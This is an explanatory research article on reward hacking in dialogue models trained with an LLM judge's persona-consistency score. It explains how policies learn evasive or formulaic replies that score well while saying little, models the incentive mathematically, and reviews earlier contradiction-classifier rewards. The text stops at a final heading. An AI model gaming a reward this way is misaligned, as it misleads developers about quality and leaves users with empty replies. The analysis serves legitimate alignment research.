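# Reward hacking in dialogue models trained on an automated judge's consistency score

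## How a consistency score becomes a training reward

A dialogue model is a language model that holds a conversation, often in the voice of a particular character. Companies build these models into games and companion apps, and researchers use them to simulate patients, students and survey respondents. The models tend to drift out of character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who turn cheerful after a single exchange. One way to correct this is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes those that earn a higher numerical reward more likely.

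The reward can come from a second language model, the *LLM judge*. Developers prompt it to check each reply against a description of the character (the *persona*) or against the character's earlier lines, and its rating is the *consistency score*. Training on this score may make the model being trained (the *policy*) more faithful to its persona, or it may teach the policy to say little and repeat safe phrases, because the judge is unlikely to find contradictions in such replies.

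Suppose the persona is Ruth, a nurse who has lived in Leeds all her life, and someone asks her where she grew up. If the policy answers that she grew up in Hull, the judge finds a contradiction and gives the reply 0. If the policy answers that she had a happy childhood and that home means a lot to her, the judge gives the reply 1, even though it doesn't say where she grew up. The judge checks only for conflict, so it gives the same score to "In Leeds, and I never left," which does answer the question.

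### The training loop

Most dialogue models first go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they learn to imitate example replies. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model and gives it nothing to copy. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it works on whole replies and teaches the model which kinds of reply are better and which to avoid. With an LLM judge, one round runs like this:

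1. The policy reads the persona and the conversation so far, and writes one or more replies.
2. The judge reads each reply next to the persona or the earlier lines and returns a verdict, which the training software turns into a number.
3. The training algorithm compares that number with a baseline, and adjusts the policy so that replies above the baseline become more likely and replies below it less likely.
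4. The adjusted policy writes new replies, and the round starts again.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists judges, trained reward models and fixed rules as possible sources of reward, and notes that a judge helps where a rule would be hard to write. A rule for agreement with a persona would be hard to write because a reply can clash with a life story in too many ways to list.

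PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are two common algorithms for the third step. PPO takes its baseline from a value function, an extra copy of the model that learns to predict the reward. The actual reward minus the prediction is the *advantage*, $A$. PPO then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

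where $\rho$ is the probability of the text under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The clip sets a limit on each update. Once a good reply has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, PPO stops pushing it up until the next batch.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without the value function. The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt (64 in the original work), and the algorithm compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

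$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the model generates eight replies to the question about where Ruth grew up. Two mention Hull and score 0. Three name Leeds, three mention only a happy childhood, and all six score 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each Hull reply has an advantage of −1.73 and each of the other six has +0.58. The update therefore reinforces the Leeds answers and the happy-childhood non-answers equally.

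After enough rounds, the Hull replies disappear and all eight replies in the group score 1. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of LLM judges in open-ended training, tracks the share of such uniform groups for this reason. In Ruth's case, further training on this prompt will not move the policy from the happy childhood replies back to the ones that mention Leeds.

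Both algorithms usually come with a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting model. Lambert gives the usual form as

$$R = R_{\text{judge}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's replies, of the log of a reply's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the starting model. GRPO normally subtracts the penalty in its objective instead of in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. According to Lambert, most systems that learn from human feedback still had such a penalty in 2026, but some setups drop it, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based check.

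The KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, not quality. If a policy settles on a single reply that the starting model gave 30% of the time, the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. If the starting model gave that reply once in a thousand times, the divergence is about 6.9. The penalty is therefore a fair defence against gibberish and other strange text that the judge scores highly, but a weak one against a bland phrase that the starting model already used often.

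### Three consistency scores

Abdulhai and colleagues ran this loop with consistency as the reward. Their policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, played the human side of a conversation, as a person getting to know a stranger, a student with a teacher, or a patient with a therapist. A second model, kept fixed during training, played the other side. They trained the policy with SFT and then with PPO, using a separate reward for each line it generated. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as the judge. They do not report the strength of any KL penalty.

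They define three scores, each computed from the judge's verdict $J(x, y)$, which is 1 if the judge finds text $y$ consistent with reference $x$ and 0 otherwise. Let $P$ be the persona and $u_1, \dots, u_T$ the policy's lines in one conversation.

**Prompt-to-line consistency** is the average verdict on each line against the persona:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, u_t)$$

If one line in ten clashes with the persona, the score is 0.9. The judge is instructed to write one sentence on the intention behind the line and whether it fits the persona, followed by YES for a contradiction or NO for none. It sees the line without the surrounding conversation, so it can't tell whether the line answers the previous question. The line about Ruth's happy childhood would therefore pass even if the judge penalized evasion.

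**Line-to-line consistency** compares each line with everything the same speaker said earlier and keeps the worst verdict:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\ \min_{i<t} J(u_i, u_t)$$

Because the score is a minimum, a line that agrees with twenty earlier lines and clashes with one scores 0. In practice, the researchers save computation by showing the judge the whole conversation and asking it to list the earlier lines that clearly conflict with the new one. That prompt doesn't include the persona. If the policy contradicts the persona by saying in every line that Ruth comes from Hull, it can score 1 on line-to-line consistency and 0 on prompt-to-line consistency.

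**Q&A consistency** leaves the spoken lines alone and tests the speaker with questions on the side. The judge writes $K$ multiple-choice questions about the persona (five, in this study), each with a reference answer $a_k$. At each turn $t$ the speaker model answers them with its persona and the conversation so far in view, which gives answers $\hat a_{t,k}$. The score is the share that match:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat a_{t,k})$$

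This can catch a slow change of belief that no single line reveals, such as a patient with social anxiety coming to like large parties. But the conversation partner never hears the answers, so a model that knows its persona perfectly and discloses none of it would score well.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained models using only the prompt-to-line score, which they judged closest to human intuition and which takes less compute than the other two.

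### Reward hacking, incomplete scores and judge errors

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while harming it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation and safety, explains that the policy does this by exploiting either omissions in the measured objective or artifacts of the measurement method. With a consistency score, these are separate problems that need different fixes.

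An *incomplete score* correctly measures one quality but ignores others, so a poor reply can deserve full marks. Abdulhai and colleagues include an example among their sample conversations, which come from models that had not yet had consistency training. The persona is Anaís, a social work student from a Puerto Rican family in Chicago, who cooks arroz con gandules and volunteers with undocumented immigrants. Her instructions tell her to take turns asking questions and to share stories about her life. In her five lines, she asks no questions, names no dishes and tells no stories. She thanks her partner twice, in identical words, for his interest in her story, and repeatedly mentions food as a way to bridge cultural gaps. The judge correctly finds no contradiction in any line, so the conversation scores 1.0.

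Deborah, another persona in the same set, lives in Fayetteville, West Virginia. Three times in a row, she says nearly the same sentence about finding solace in the parks and trails of Duluth. The judge gives all three lines 0, but its explanations cite only the fact that she doesn't live in Duluth. It presumably wouldn't have penalized the repetition if she had talked about West Virginia instead.

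A *judge error* is a verdict that the judge's own criterion does not support. One sample student's persona likes to connect historical, artistic and scientific themes, and the student does this in each of its lines in a lesson on Zeus. According to the judge's explanations, the lines fit the persona. Yet three of the five explanations end in YES, the code for a contradiction, so the student scores 0.4.

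That error lowers the policy's reward. Errors that raise the reward are more dangerous in training, because the policy can learn to exploit them. The same samples include a student who is supposed to learn by proposing real-world case studies but instead comments on Napoleon's charisma for five lines. Three of the judge's explanations explicitly describe the line as contradicting the student's background, yet the conversation still scores 1.0.

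Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version of the problem. They write the judge's score for a reply $y$ as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the reply, $B$ the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ random noise. Reward hacking is then a stretch of training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. The equation suits judges with a weakness for long answers or for self-praise. It suits Anaís less well, since a judge that correctly reports the absence of contradictions has shown no bias. There the gap between score and quality comes from the developers' choice of what to score.

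When a policy becomes more consistent by saying less, it makes sense to count this as reward hacking, although on a strict reading it isn't, because consistency was the target and it increased. Abdulhai and colleagues want simulated people who are realistic enough to train and test other systems on, and a simulated patient who reveals nothing is little use to a trainee therapist. The policy earns more reward without serving that purpose better.

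Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between judge errors and gaps in the scoring criteria, and show how to test for each. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a judge that marked answers against a checklist (a *rubric*). To find judge errors, they had three stronger judges mark the same answers against the same checklist, and looked for points that the training judge had awarded and all three rejected. To find gaps in the checklist, they compared strong judges that used it with strong judges that assessed the answers freely. A better training judge greatly reduced the errors but did not close the gaps. Judges with the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The tasks were far from persona dialogue, but the distinction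 applies there too. A judge that detected contradictions perfectly would have given the Zeus student full marks and continued to give them to Anaís.

### Evasive and formulaic replies

The suspected damage takes two forms. An *evasive reply* avoids specific claims or commitments that the conversation calls for. A *formulaic reply* reuses phrases or structures from other turns or conversations. The two often appear together, and Lambert lists both stock phrases and uninformative, hedging answers among the common signs of excessive optimisation in early chat models. But either can occur without the other. A policy could evade every question in fresh words, or open every line with "As a nurse from Leeds" and then give a precise answer, so a study that measures only one form can miss the other.

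The most direct measure of evasion is the number of specific claims per reply. An evaluator lists the claims, such as a place, job, date or event, that someone could check against the persona or later lines. "In Leeds, and I never left" contains two. The reply about a happy childhood contains at most one, which almost any persona would allow. The evaluator has to consider the situation when interpreting the count, since a simple thank-you needs no claims.

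A second measure is the share of direct questions that the policy answers. Research on political interviews already has categories for this. *PolERo* (2026), a dataset of evasion by Romanian politicians, uses a scheme from Thomas and colleagues (2024) that sorts answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives its classifier finer labels within these categories, including "general" for information that lacks the requested specificity and others for half-answers, changes of subject and open refusals. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) has a model identify the core of the question, then decide whether the answer supplies it, with a verdict of yes, partially or no. The share is the proportion of yes verdicts. Unlike the prompt-to-line judge, this evaluator needs to see the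 question.

Formulaic replies are easier to count, because software can compare the wording. Several measures work within one conversation:

- *Opening variety* is the number of different five-word openings divided by the number of messages. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses it on simulated social media users. Anaís's five lines have three different openings between them, which gives 0.6.
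- *Overlap with earlier turns* is the measure in the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026). It compares each new sentence with every earlier one by the share of word pairs they have in common and keeps the highest value. Up to 0.4 the turn scores 1 for diversity, from 0.6 it scores 0, and in between the score falls in a straight line. If the software splits sentences at full stops, Anaís's second thank-you is a perfect match with her first and scores 0.
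- *Self-BLEU* applies a standard measure of overlap in short word sequences to a model's own output. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) calculates it separately for each speaker in a conversation to detect formulaic patterns.
- *Distinct-n* is the number of different sequences of *n* words divided by the total number. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) applies it to alternative continuations of the same dialogue. It tends to fall as texts get longer, so a fair comparison needs samples of similar length.

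A policy can vary its wording within every conversation and still give all its personas the same voice. To detect this, *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* represents the vocabulary of each simulated person as a vector and averages the cosine distance between all pairs. A value near 0 means the personas have converged on the same words. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* compares whole conversations in a similar way, but its vectors represent meaning, so the comparison also detects the same content in different words.

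These numbers mean little without a baseline from the same personas before training. Abdulhai and colleagues include a patient called Henry, a construction manager who hides his frustration behind jokes and sees no point in talking about feelings. A policy that plays Henry well will dodge many of the therapist's questions, so the warning sign is a rise in dodging among personas who have no reason to dodge.

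## What the scoring rule favours in theory

The vague answer about where Ruth grew up scores the same as the one that names Leeds, so vagueness neither raises nor lowers the score. Vague replies gain an advantage when specific ones lose marks more often. The size of that advantage depends more on whether the policy can learn which claims the judge will flag than on how strict the judge is.

A small model makes this precise. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the judge flags each specific claim with a probability of 5%, independently of the other claims, and fails a reply if it flags anything in it. A reply with $n$ claims then passes with probability

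$$0.95^n$$

A reply with five claims passes with probability 0.774, and a reply with no claims always passes.

The 5% includes both real contradictions and false alarms. A careful policy can avoid contradicting the facts in its persona, but those facts won't cover every question. If someone asks Ruth for the name of her first patient, any name she gives is an invention, and the judge may or may not accept it.

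### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let $b$ be the strength of the KL penalty, which the formula in the previous section called $\lambda$. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}$$

The favoured distribution is the starting model's probability for each reply $y$, multiplied by $e^{r(y)/b}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Physicists call this a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it in the 2000s and language-model researchers later rediscovered it largely independently. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the judge's verdict on the same reply varies, $r(y)$ is the average reward.

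The formula implies that training multiplies the odds of one reply against another by $e^{d/b}$, where $d$ is the difference between their rewards. When the penalty is weak, $b$ is small, so even a modest difference in reward can have a large effect on the odds.

### When the policy can predict the verdicts

Suppose first that the judge always gives the same reply the same verdict, and that the policy can learn to predict it. Of the starting model's five-claim replies, 77.4% always pass and 22.6% always fail. Vague replies and specific replies that pass get a weight of $e^{1/b}$, while replies that fail get a weight of 1. At $b = 0.05$ the larger weight is about 485 million, so the failing replies almost disappear.

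Passing replies keep their odds relative to each other. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as $b$ shrinks, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to replies that pass. This "filtered model" is the closest to the starting model of all the policies that always pass.

Vague replies therefore become more likely only because training has removed some specific ones. The odds of a vague reply over a specific one rise by a factor of at most 1/0.774, or about 1.29. If the starting model was vague 20% of the time and made five claims in each of its other replies, the trained policy is vague about 24% of the time. Its average score rises from 0.82 to 1, and it still mentions Leeds but no longer mentions Hull.

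### When it cannot

Now suppose that the same five-claim reply passes on one occasion and fails on another, or that the policy can't tell the replies that will fail from the ones that won't. Every five-claim reply then has an average reward of 0.774, and the policy has no safe specific replies to fall back on. The odds of a vague reply rise by

$$e^{(1-0.774)/b} = e^{0.226/b}$$

At $b = 0.05$, training multiplies the odds of a vague answer by about 92. A model that was vague 20% of the time before training becomes vague 96% of the time.

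| KL strength $b$ | Rise in the odds of vagueness, predictable verdicts | Rise in the odds of vagueness, unpredictable verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 1.24 times | 1.57 times |
| 0.2 | 1.29 times | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.29 times | 9.6 times |
| 0.05 | 1.29 times | 92 times |

The judge is equally strict in both columns, and the developers want the same thing in both, so the strong pull towards vagueness comes from the unpredictability of the verdicts and not from the wish for consistency alone. Making the verdicts even partly predictable would weaken that pull considerably. If the policy could predict four in five of the flags, leaving a random risk of 1% per claim, the odds at $b = 0.05$ would rise by a factor of about 3.3 instead of 92.

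If the judge's verdicts are unpredictable, the policy can raise its score only by making fewer claims. To get from 0.82 to 0.95, it has to cut the share of five-claim replies from 80% to 22%. Replies would probably lose claims gradually before becoming empty, because removing any claim raises the score. At $b = 0.05$, dropping one claim out of five multiplies a reply's odds by about 2.3, and dropping the last claim multiplies them by 2.7.

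This also affects how developers choose $b$. Dymetman points out that $b$ means little by itself, because the pass rate it produces depends on how often the starting model already passed. Suppose a team weakens the penalty until the average score reaches 0.95. If the verdicts are predictable, the team can stop at a $b$ of about 0.7, where little has changed. If they are unpredictable, it has to lower $b$ to about 0.09 to get the same score, and by then 78% of the replies are vague.

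Asking the judge several times helps only if the software combines the verdicts in the right way. Suppose the judge's verdict on the same reply varies from call to call. The average of three verdicts still has an expected value of 0.774 for a five-claim reply, so averaging doesn't change the incentive. A majority vote raises the pass rate to 0.87 and cuts the increase in odds from a factor of 92 to about 14.

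### Signs of unpredictable verdicts

The judge's verdicts on invented details are uneven in the sample conversations that Abdulhai and colleagues published, though there are too few conversations to give a flag rate. Two of the simulated patients talk about their parents, whom their personas don't mention. Alex, an IT technician with imposter syndrome, describes a father who worried a lot and played down his own achievements, and the judge rejects the line as inconsistent. Casey, a student with social anxiety, describes parents who asked for her opinions and then dismissed them. The judge accepts this line on the grounds that it reflects her experience, although her persona doesn't mention that experience.

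The judge also gives different verdicts on two similar fears that Alex expresses. It rejects his fear that one wrong move will bring everything crashing down, but later accepts his fear that people will find him out.

Another character, Ethan, works at a brewery in Wisconsin, where he grew up. The judge flags him for telling his partner that he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue, and again for describing how he rappelled down a cliff to reach a stranded hiker. It then passes three lines about his five years with the non-profit, its mission and its work with underserved communities. The job is still invented, but these lines contain no details that plainly clash with his persona. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to contradict its persona in general terms.

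### Training without a penalty, or short of the optimum

Without a KL penalty, all policies that always pass get the same reward, as Dymetman notes. A policy that repeats one safe line scores as high as one that gives the full variety of safe replies, so which of them training produces depends on the algorithm.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does in this situation. They study correct and incorrect solutions under an unreliable checker, but their equation uses only the pass rates of the two groups, so it should carry over to vague and specific replies. Let $p$ be the share of specific replies, $J$ the pass rate of vague replies minus that of specific ones, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

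$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

In the example $J$ is 0.226, so $p$ falls towards zero. A smaller gap would only slow the fall. Without a KL penalty, even a gap of one percentage point would make the policy vague with enough training, if the policy couldn't tell safe claims from unsafe ones. If vague replies failed more often than specific ones, $J$ would be negative and the policy would come to favour specific replies. Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python and confirmed that the direction reverses at $J = 0$, but they did not test dialogue.

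Their analysis also predicts formulaic replies. When several kinds of reply pass equally often, GRPO converges on the one the starting model gave most often. Ruth might settle on "In Leeds, and I never left" or on her happy childhood, depending on which was more common at the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward. A KL penalty works against the narrowing, but developers have to tune the penalty carefully to stop it.

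A policy can collapse even with a penalty and perfectly predictable verdicts if it can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman demonstrates this with strings of three symbols from an alphabet of three. A string passes if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible strings. The policy picks the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first symbol directly. At $b = 0.2$, 97% of its output consists of the three strings that repeat a single symbol, and at $b = 0.1$, 97% is just one of those strings. The policy almost never produces the other six valid strings, which make up about half of the filtered model's output. Policies with the same limitation can come much closer to the filtered model, but training with a weak penalty doesn't select them because they pass less often.

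By analogy, a dialogue policy that can't track which details clash can still learn one line that never clashes with anything. Dymetman's experiments also suggest training with a moderate penalty before switching to a weak one. A policy that could represent the filtered model still collapsed when trained with a weak penalty from the start, but it collapsed much less when it was first trained with a moderate one.

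*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents the penalty more optimistically. It concludes that the policy can't collapse, because the best policy gives a probability above zero to every reply that the starting model could produce. The probability is above zero, but this offers little protection when it is tiny. In the example, with unpredictable verdicts and $b = 0.01$, specific replies have a probability of about one in 1.7 billion.

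Vague replies gain from a slightly higher average score. This problem also differs from a better-known weakness of KL penalties. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare outputs get enormous undeserved rewards. A consistency score can't give such rewards because it only ranges from 0 to 1.

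### How much rests on the assumptions

The figure of 92 depends on several assumptions, and most of the realistic changes make it smaller.

- *Number of claims.* Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their chat partners and students to keep each line under two sentences, which leaves little room for five claims. With two claims per line the odds rise about 7 times.
- *Independence.* If the judge tends to flag all the claims in a reply or none of them, a five-claim reply passes up to 95% of the time. The odds then rise as little as 2.7 times.
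- *Safe vagueness.* A judge may also fail vague replies. If it fails 5% of them, the odds rise 34 times.
- *The scale of the reward.* The standard deviation by which GRPO divides is never more than 0.5 for pass-or-fail scores. The division at least doubles the differences between rewards, so the same $b$ allows a stronger pull than the table suggests.
- *Reaching the optimum.* The formula describes the end point of training. A short run may stop well before it, or the policy may collapse in the way that Dymetman describes.

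The model also treats each prompt separately, whereas real training covers many personas at once, which probably favours vagueness even more. The policy has to learn which town is safe to name for each persona, but "home means a lot to me" is safe for nearly all of them, so training on almost any persona can reinforce it.

### What the three consistency scores leave out

The model assumes that a vague reply is not scored lower for being vague. Whether that holds for Abdulhai and colleagues' scores depends on what the software shows the judge, which they document in their appendix.

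The prompt-to-line judge sees each line in isolation, so it misses both repetition and unanswered questions, and a safe line earns full marks every time the policy uses it. In the samples, the judge easily connects empty lines to the persona, even though it is instructed to consider the intention behind a line. When Deborah thanks her partner for sharing a passion for nature, the judge connects this to her Appalachian childhood and passes it.

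One of the simulated students is supposed to ask for personalised questions and for silent time to think. The student asks for neither and instead asks the teacher five ordinary questions about neurons. In its explanations, the judge describes all five as typical of someone who likes to study alone. It even passes the last line, in which the student model also wrote the teacher's answer. The easiest line to get past this judge is therefore a general remark that touches on a theme from the persona, similar to Anaís's remarks about food and cultural gaps.

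Under the line-to-line score, repetition is the safest choice because a repeated line can't conflict with itself. Copying the partner is nearly as safe, since only the speaker's own earlier lines count. Deborah's sentence about the parks of Duluth repeats word for word what her partner, who lives there, has just said. It doesn't conflict with anything Deborah said before, so a judge that followed the line-to-line instructions would pass it.

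This score should also penalise specific claims more as the conversation goes on, because each new claim can conflict with more earlier ones. Suppose any two claims from different lines have a 0.1% chance of conflict. If a speaker makes five claims per line, the tenth line adds 225 pairs that could conflict and passes about 80% of the time. With one claim per line, it adds only nine pairs and passes 99% of the time.

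Abdulhai and colleagues found no such decline in the scores they measured before training. For two of their models, line-to-line consistency rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line consistency fell. They suspect that lines that have drifted from the persona tend to agree with one another, so they consider the line-to-line score less reliable. More repetition in long conversations could also produce this pattern.

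Another problem, which Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) raise in *PICon*, is that comparing lines in pairs can miss a contradiction spread over three. In their example, a speaker names a spouse, later says that this person died in 2004, and then dates the marriage to 2018. No two of these lines conflict. The criticism applies more to the line-to-line formula than to the software, which shows the judge the whole history. But the judge still has to name individual earlier lines that conflict with the new one, and in the example neither earlier line does.

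The difference between definition and software matters more in the Q&A test. Abdulhai and colleagues define the answers as ones inferred from the dialogue so far, but their software also shows Ruth the persona, which is the only reason she does well if she has said nothing about herself. Vague conversation may even help her, because an invented detail in the transcript could lead her to a wrong answer later.

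If the answers had to come from the transcript alone, the same Ruth could only guess, and with five options per question she would score about 0.2. That version would reward disclosure, but it might also teach the policy to replace evasive replies with formulaic ones that recite its persona in the opening lines.

None of the three scores gives credit for answering. Kim and colleagues add that credit in their own test, because they expect a speaker who keeps saying "I don't know" to get "vacuously high scores" for consistency. They measure the share of turns with a substantive answer, $S_{\text{coop}}$, and the share without a contradiction, $S_{\text{nc}}$, and combine them in a harmonic mean:

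$$\text{IC} = \frac{2\, S_{\text{coop}}\, S_{\text{nc}}}{S_{\text{coop}} + S_{\text{nc}}}$$

In the example, a policy that always answers with five claims would score 0.87, and one that never gives a substantive answer would score 0. Used as a training reward, this score would reverse the preference for saying nothing, but it would still favour replies with just enough content to count as an answer, because one claim gets the same credit as five with less risk.

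The two shares can differ widely in practice. The 63 people whom Kim and colleagues interviewed avoided contradiction in 94% of turns and gave substantive answers in 86%. Simulated people from the Twin 2K 500 dataset, run on Gemini 3 Flash without consistency training, avoided contradiction in 98% of turns but gave substantive answers in 38%. For the "Consistent LLM" from Abdulhai and colleagues' project, the figures were 96% and 20%.

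## Earlier dialogue training against contradiction classifiers

Before developers could prompt a language model to act as a judge, they scored consistency with small classifiers trained on labelled sentence pairs. In this task, called natural language inference, the label *entailment* means the first sentence supports the second, *contradiction* means they conflict, and *neutral* covers everything else.

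Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, adapted the task to personas. Their 310,110 sentence pairs come from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers who each play a character described by four or five facts. Annotators reduced each fact to a triple such as "I, have pet, dog". Two sentences with the same triple are labeled as entailment, and pairs with a swapped detail as contradiction. The neutral pairs include greetings and remarks such as "the weather is ok today". *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019) also labels "I don't know" as neutral, so the label covers both harmless small talk and evasion. Researchers still use these labels, and *MoCoRP* (2025) reviews several persona methods that depend on them.

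### What a neutral reply earns

The incentive depends on how the reward treats neutral replies. Suppose Ruth's persona contains the fact "I have lived in Leeds all my life":

| Question and reply | Label | Reward if only contradiction counts | Reward if entailment also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did you grow up? "In Hull." | Contradiction | −1 | −1 |
| Where did you grow up? "I had a happy childhood." | Neutral | 0 | 0 |
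| Where did you grow up? "In Leeds, and I never left." | Entailment | 0 | +1 |
| Do you like football? "I've always lived in Leeds." | Entailment | 0 | +1 |

Only a reward for entailment scores the answer higher than the vague reply, but it gives the same score to a persona fact unrelated to the question.

Several early methods penalized only contradiction. Welleck and colleagues' system ranked a candidate reply lower if it contradicted the persona. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) trained a model to give contradictory lines a low probability and used both entailing and neutral lines as good examples. The model assigned a higher probability to a neutral line than to a contradictory one in 18% of cases before this training and 78% afterwards. This test used ready-made lines, so it doesn't show whether the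 model's own replies became vaguer. The LLM-judged score that Abdulhai and colleagues later trained on also has only two verdicts.

*Will I Sound Like Me?*, a 2020 study of persona consistency, points out that a model could reach perfect consistency with boring replies that hardly vary. For that reason, the study's human raters also scored how engaging the replies were.

The classifiers were also error-prone. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) merges entailment and neutral into a "non-contradiction" class. Its best detector flagged 5.5% of lines written by people as contradictions, and fewer than one in four of the chatbot lines it flagged were real contradictions. When the researchers used it to choose among a chatbot's candidate replies, the share of replies it flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%. The share that human judges considered contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Most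 of the apparent gain therefore came from choosing contradictions that the detector missed.

### Two rewards that pay for entailment

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used an inference classifier's verdict as a reward for reinforcement learning. Let $E_i$ be the classifier's confidence that persona fact $i$ entails the reply, and $C_i$ its confidence that the two conflict. The consistency reward is

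$$R_{\text{cons}} = \max_i E_i - \max_i C_i$$

Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, average over all $n$ facts instead, and count contradiction double ($\beta = 2$):

$$R_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E_i - \beta\, C_i\right)$$

A reply that restates one persona fact gets nearly the full score under the first formula, and a second fact adds almost nothing. The average keeps rising with each additional fact, so it is highest for a reply that restates the whole persona.

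Both formulas still leave the model some incentive to be vague. Suppose a claim has a probability $q$ of matching a persona fact and otherwise contradicts it. Its expected reward is higher than that of a neutral reply only if $q > \beta/(1+\beta)$, which is one half for Song and colleagues (where $\beta$ is in effect 1) and two thirds for Mesgar and colleagues. An invented detail on which the persona is silent, such as the name of Ruth's first patient, receives a reward of at most zero.

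Both teams added other terms to the reward because an inference classifier doesn't measure fluency or relevance. Song and colleagues gave 40% of the weight to a naturalness score from a second classifier, which they kept training to distinguish the policy's replies from human ones. Mesgar and colleagues gave 40% to consistency, 16% to similarity in meaning to the partner's last line, 22% to fluency according to a language model, and 22% to a penalty for repeated words.

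### Consistency reward without the other terms

Both teams also trained versions on the consistency reward alone. Song and colleagues evaluated theirs with a separate inference classifier that had played no part in the training. Their measure of variety was distinct-2, the version of distinct-n for word pairs:

| Reward used | Entailed | Contradictory | Neutral | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
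| None (imitation only) | 13.2% | 12.1% | 74.7% | 0.082 |
| Naturalness | 14.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% | 0.108 |
| Consistency | 17.1% | 7.2% | 75.7% | 0.052 |
| Both | 19.1% | 5.6% | 75.4% | 0.128 |

Training on the consistency reward alone cut variety by more than a third, and the replies became less fluent and less similar to human ones. The share of neutral replies rose by only one percentage point, so the policy mostly replaced contradictions with restated facts. The wording became formulaic, but there was little sign that the replies became vaguer.

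Mesgar and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same problem. One policy, whose persona liked hunting, answered both a greeting and a question about hobbies with the word "hunting" six times. Another kept telling its partner that it fixed airplanes. On average, 36% of the words in a reply were repetitions, compared with about 10% under the full reward.

When Mesgar and colleagues trained on fluency alone, the policy gave vague replies. They compared each reply with every persona fact and found that 99.35% of the pairs were neutral, 0.46% were entailed and 0.20% were contradictory. Training on the consistency reward alone gave 34% entailed and 1.36% contradictory pairs. A score that counted only contradictions would therefore have ranked the fluency-trained policy, whose replies contained almost nothing about its persona, above the one trained for consistency. Mesgar and colleagues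 call neutral replies "a trivial way to avoid contradictory responses".

### Results with the full rewards

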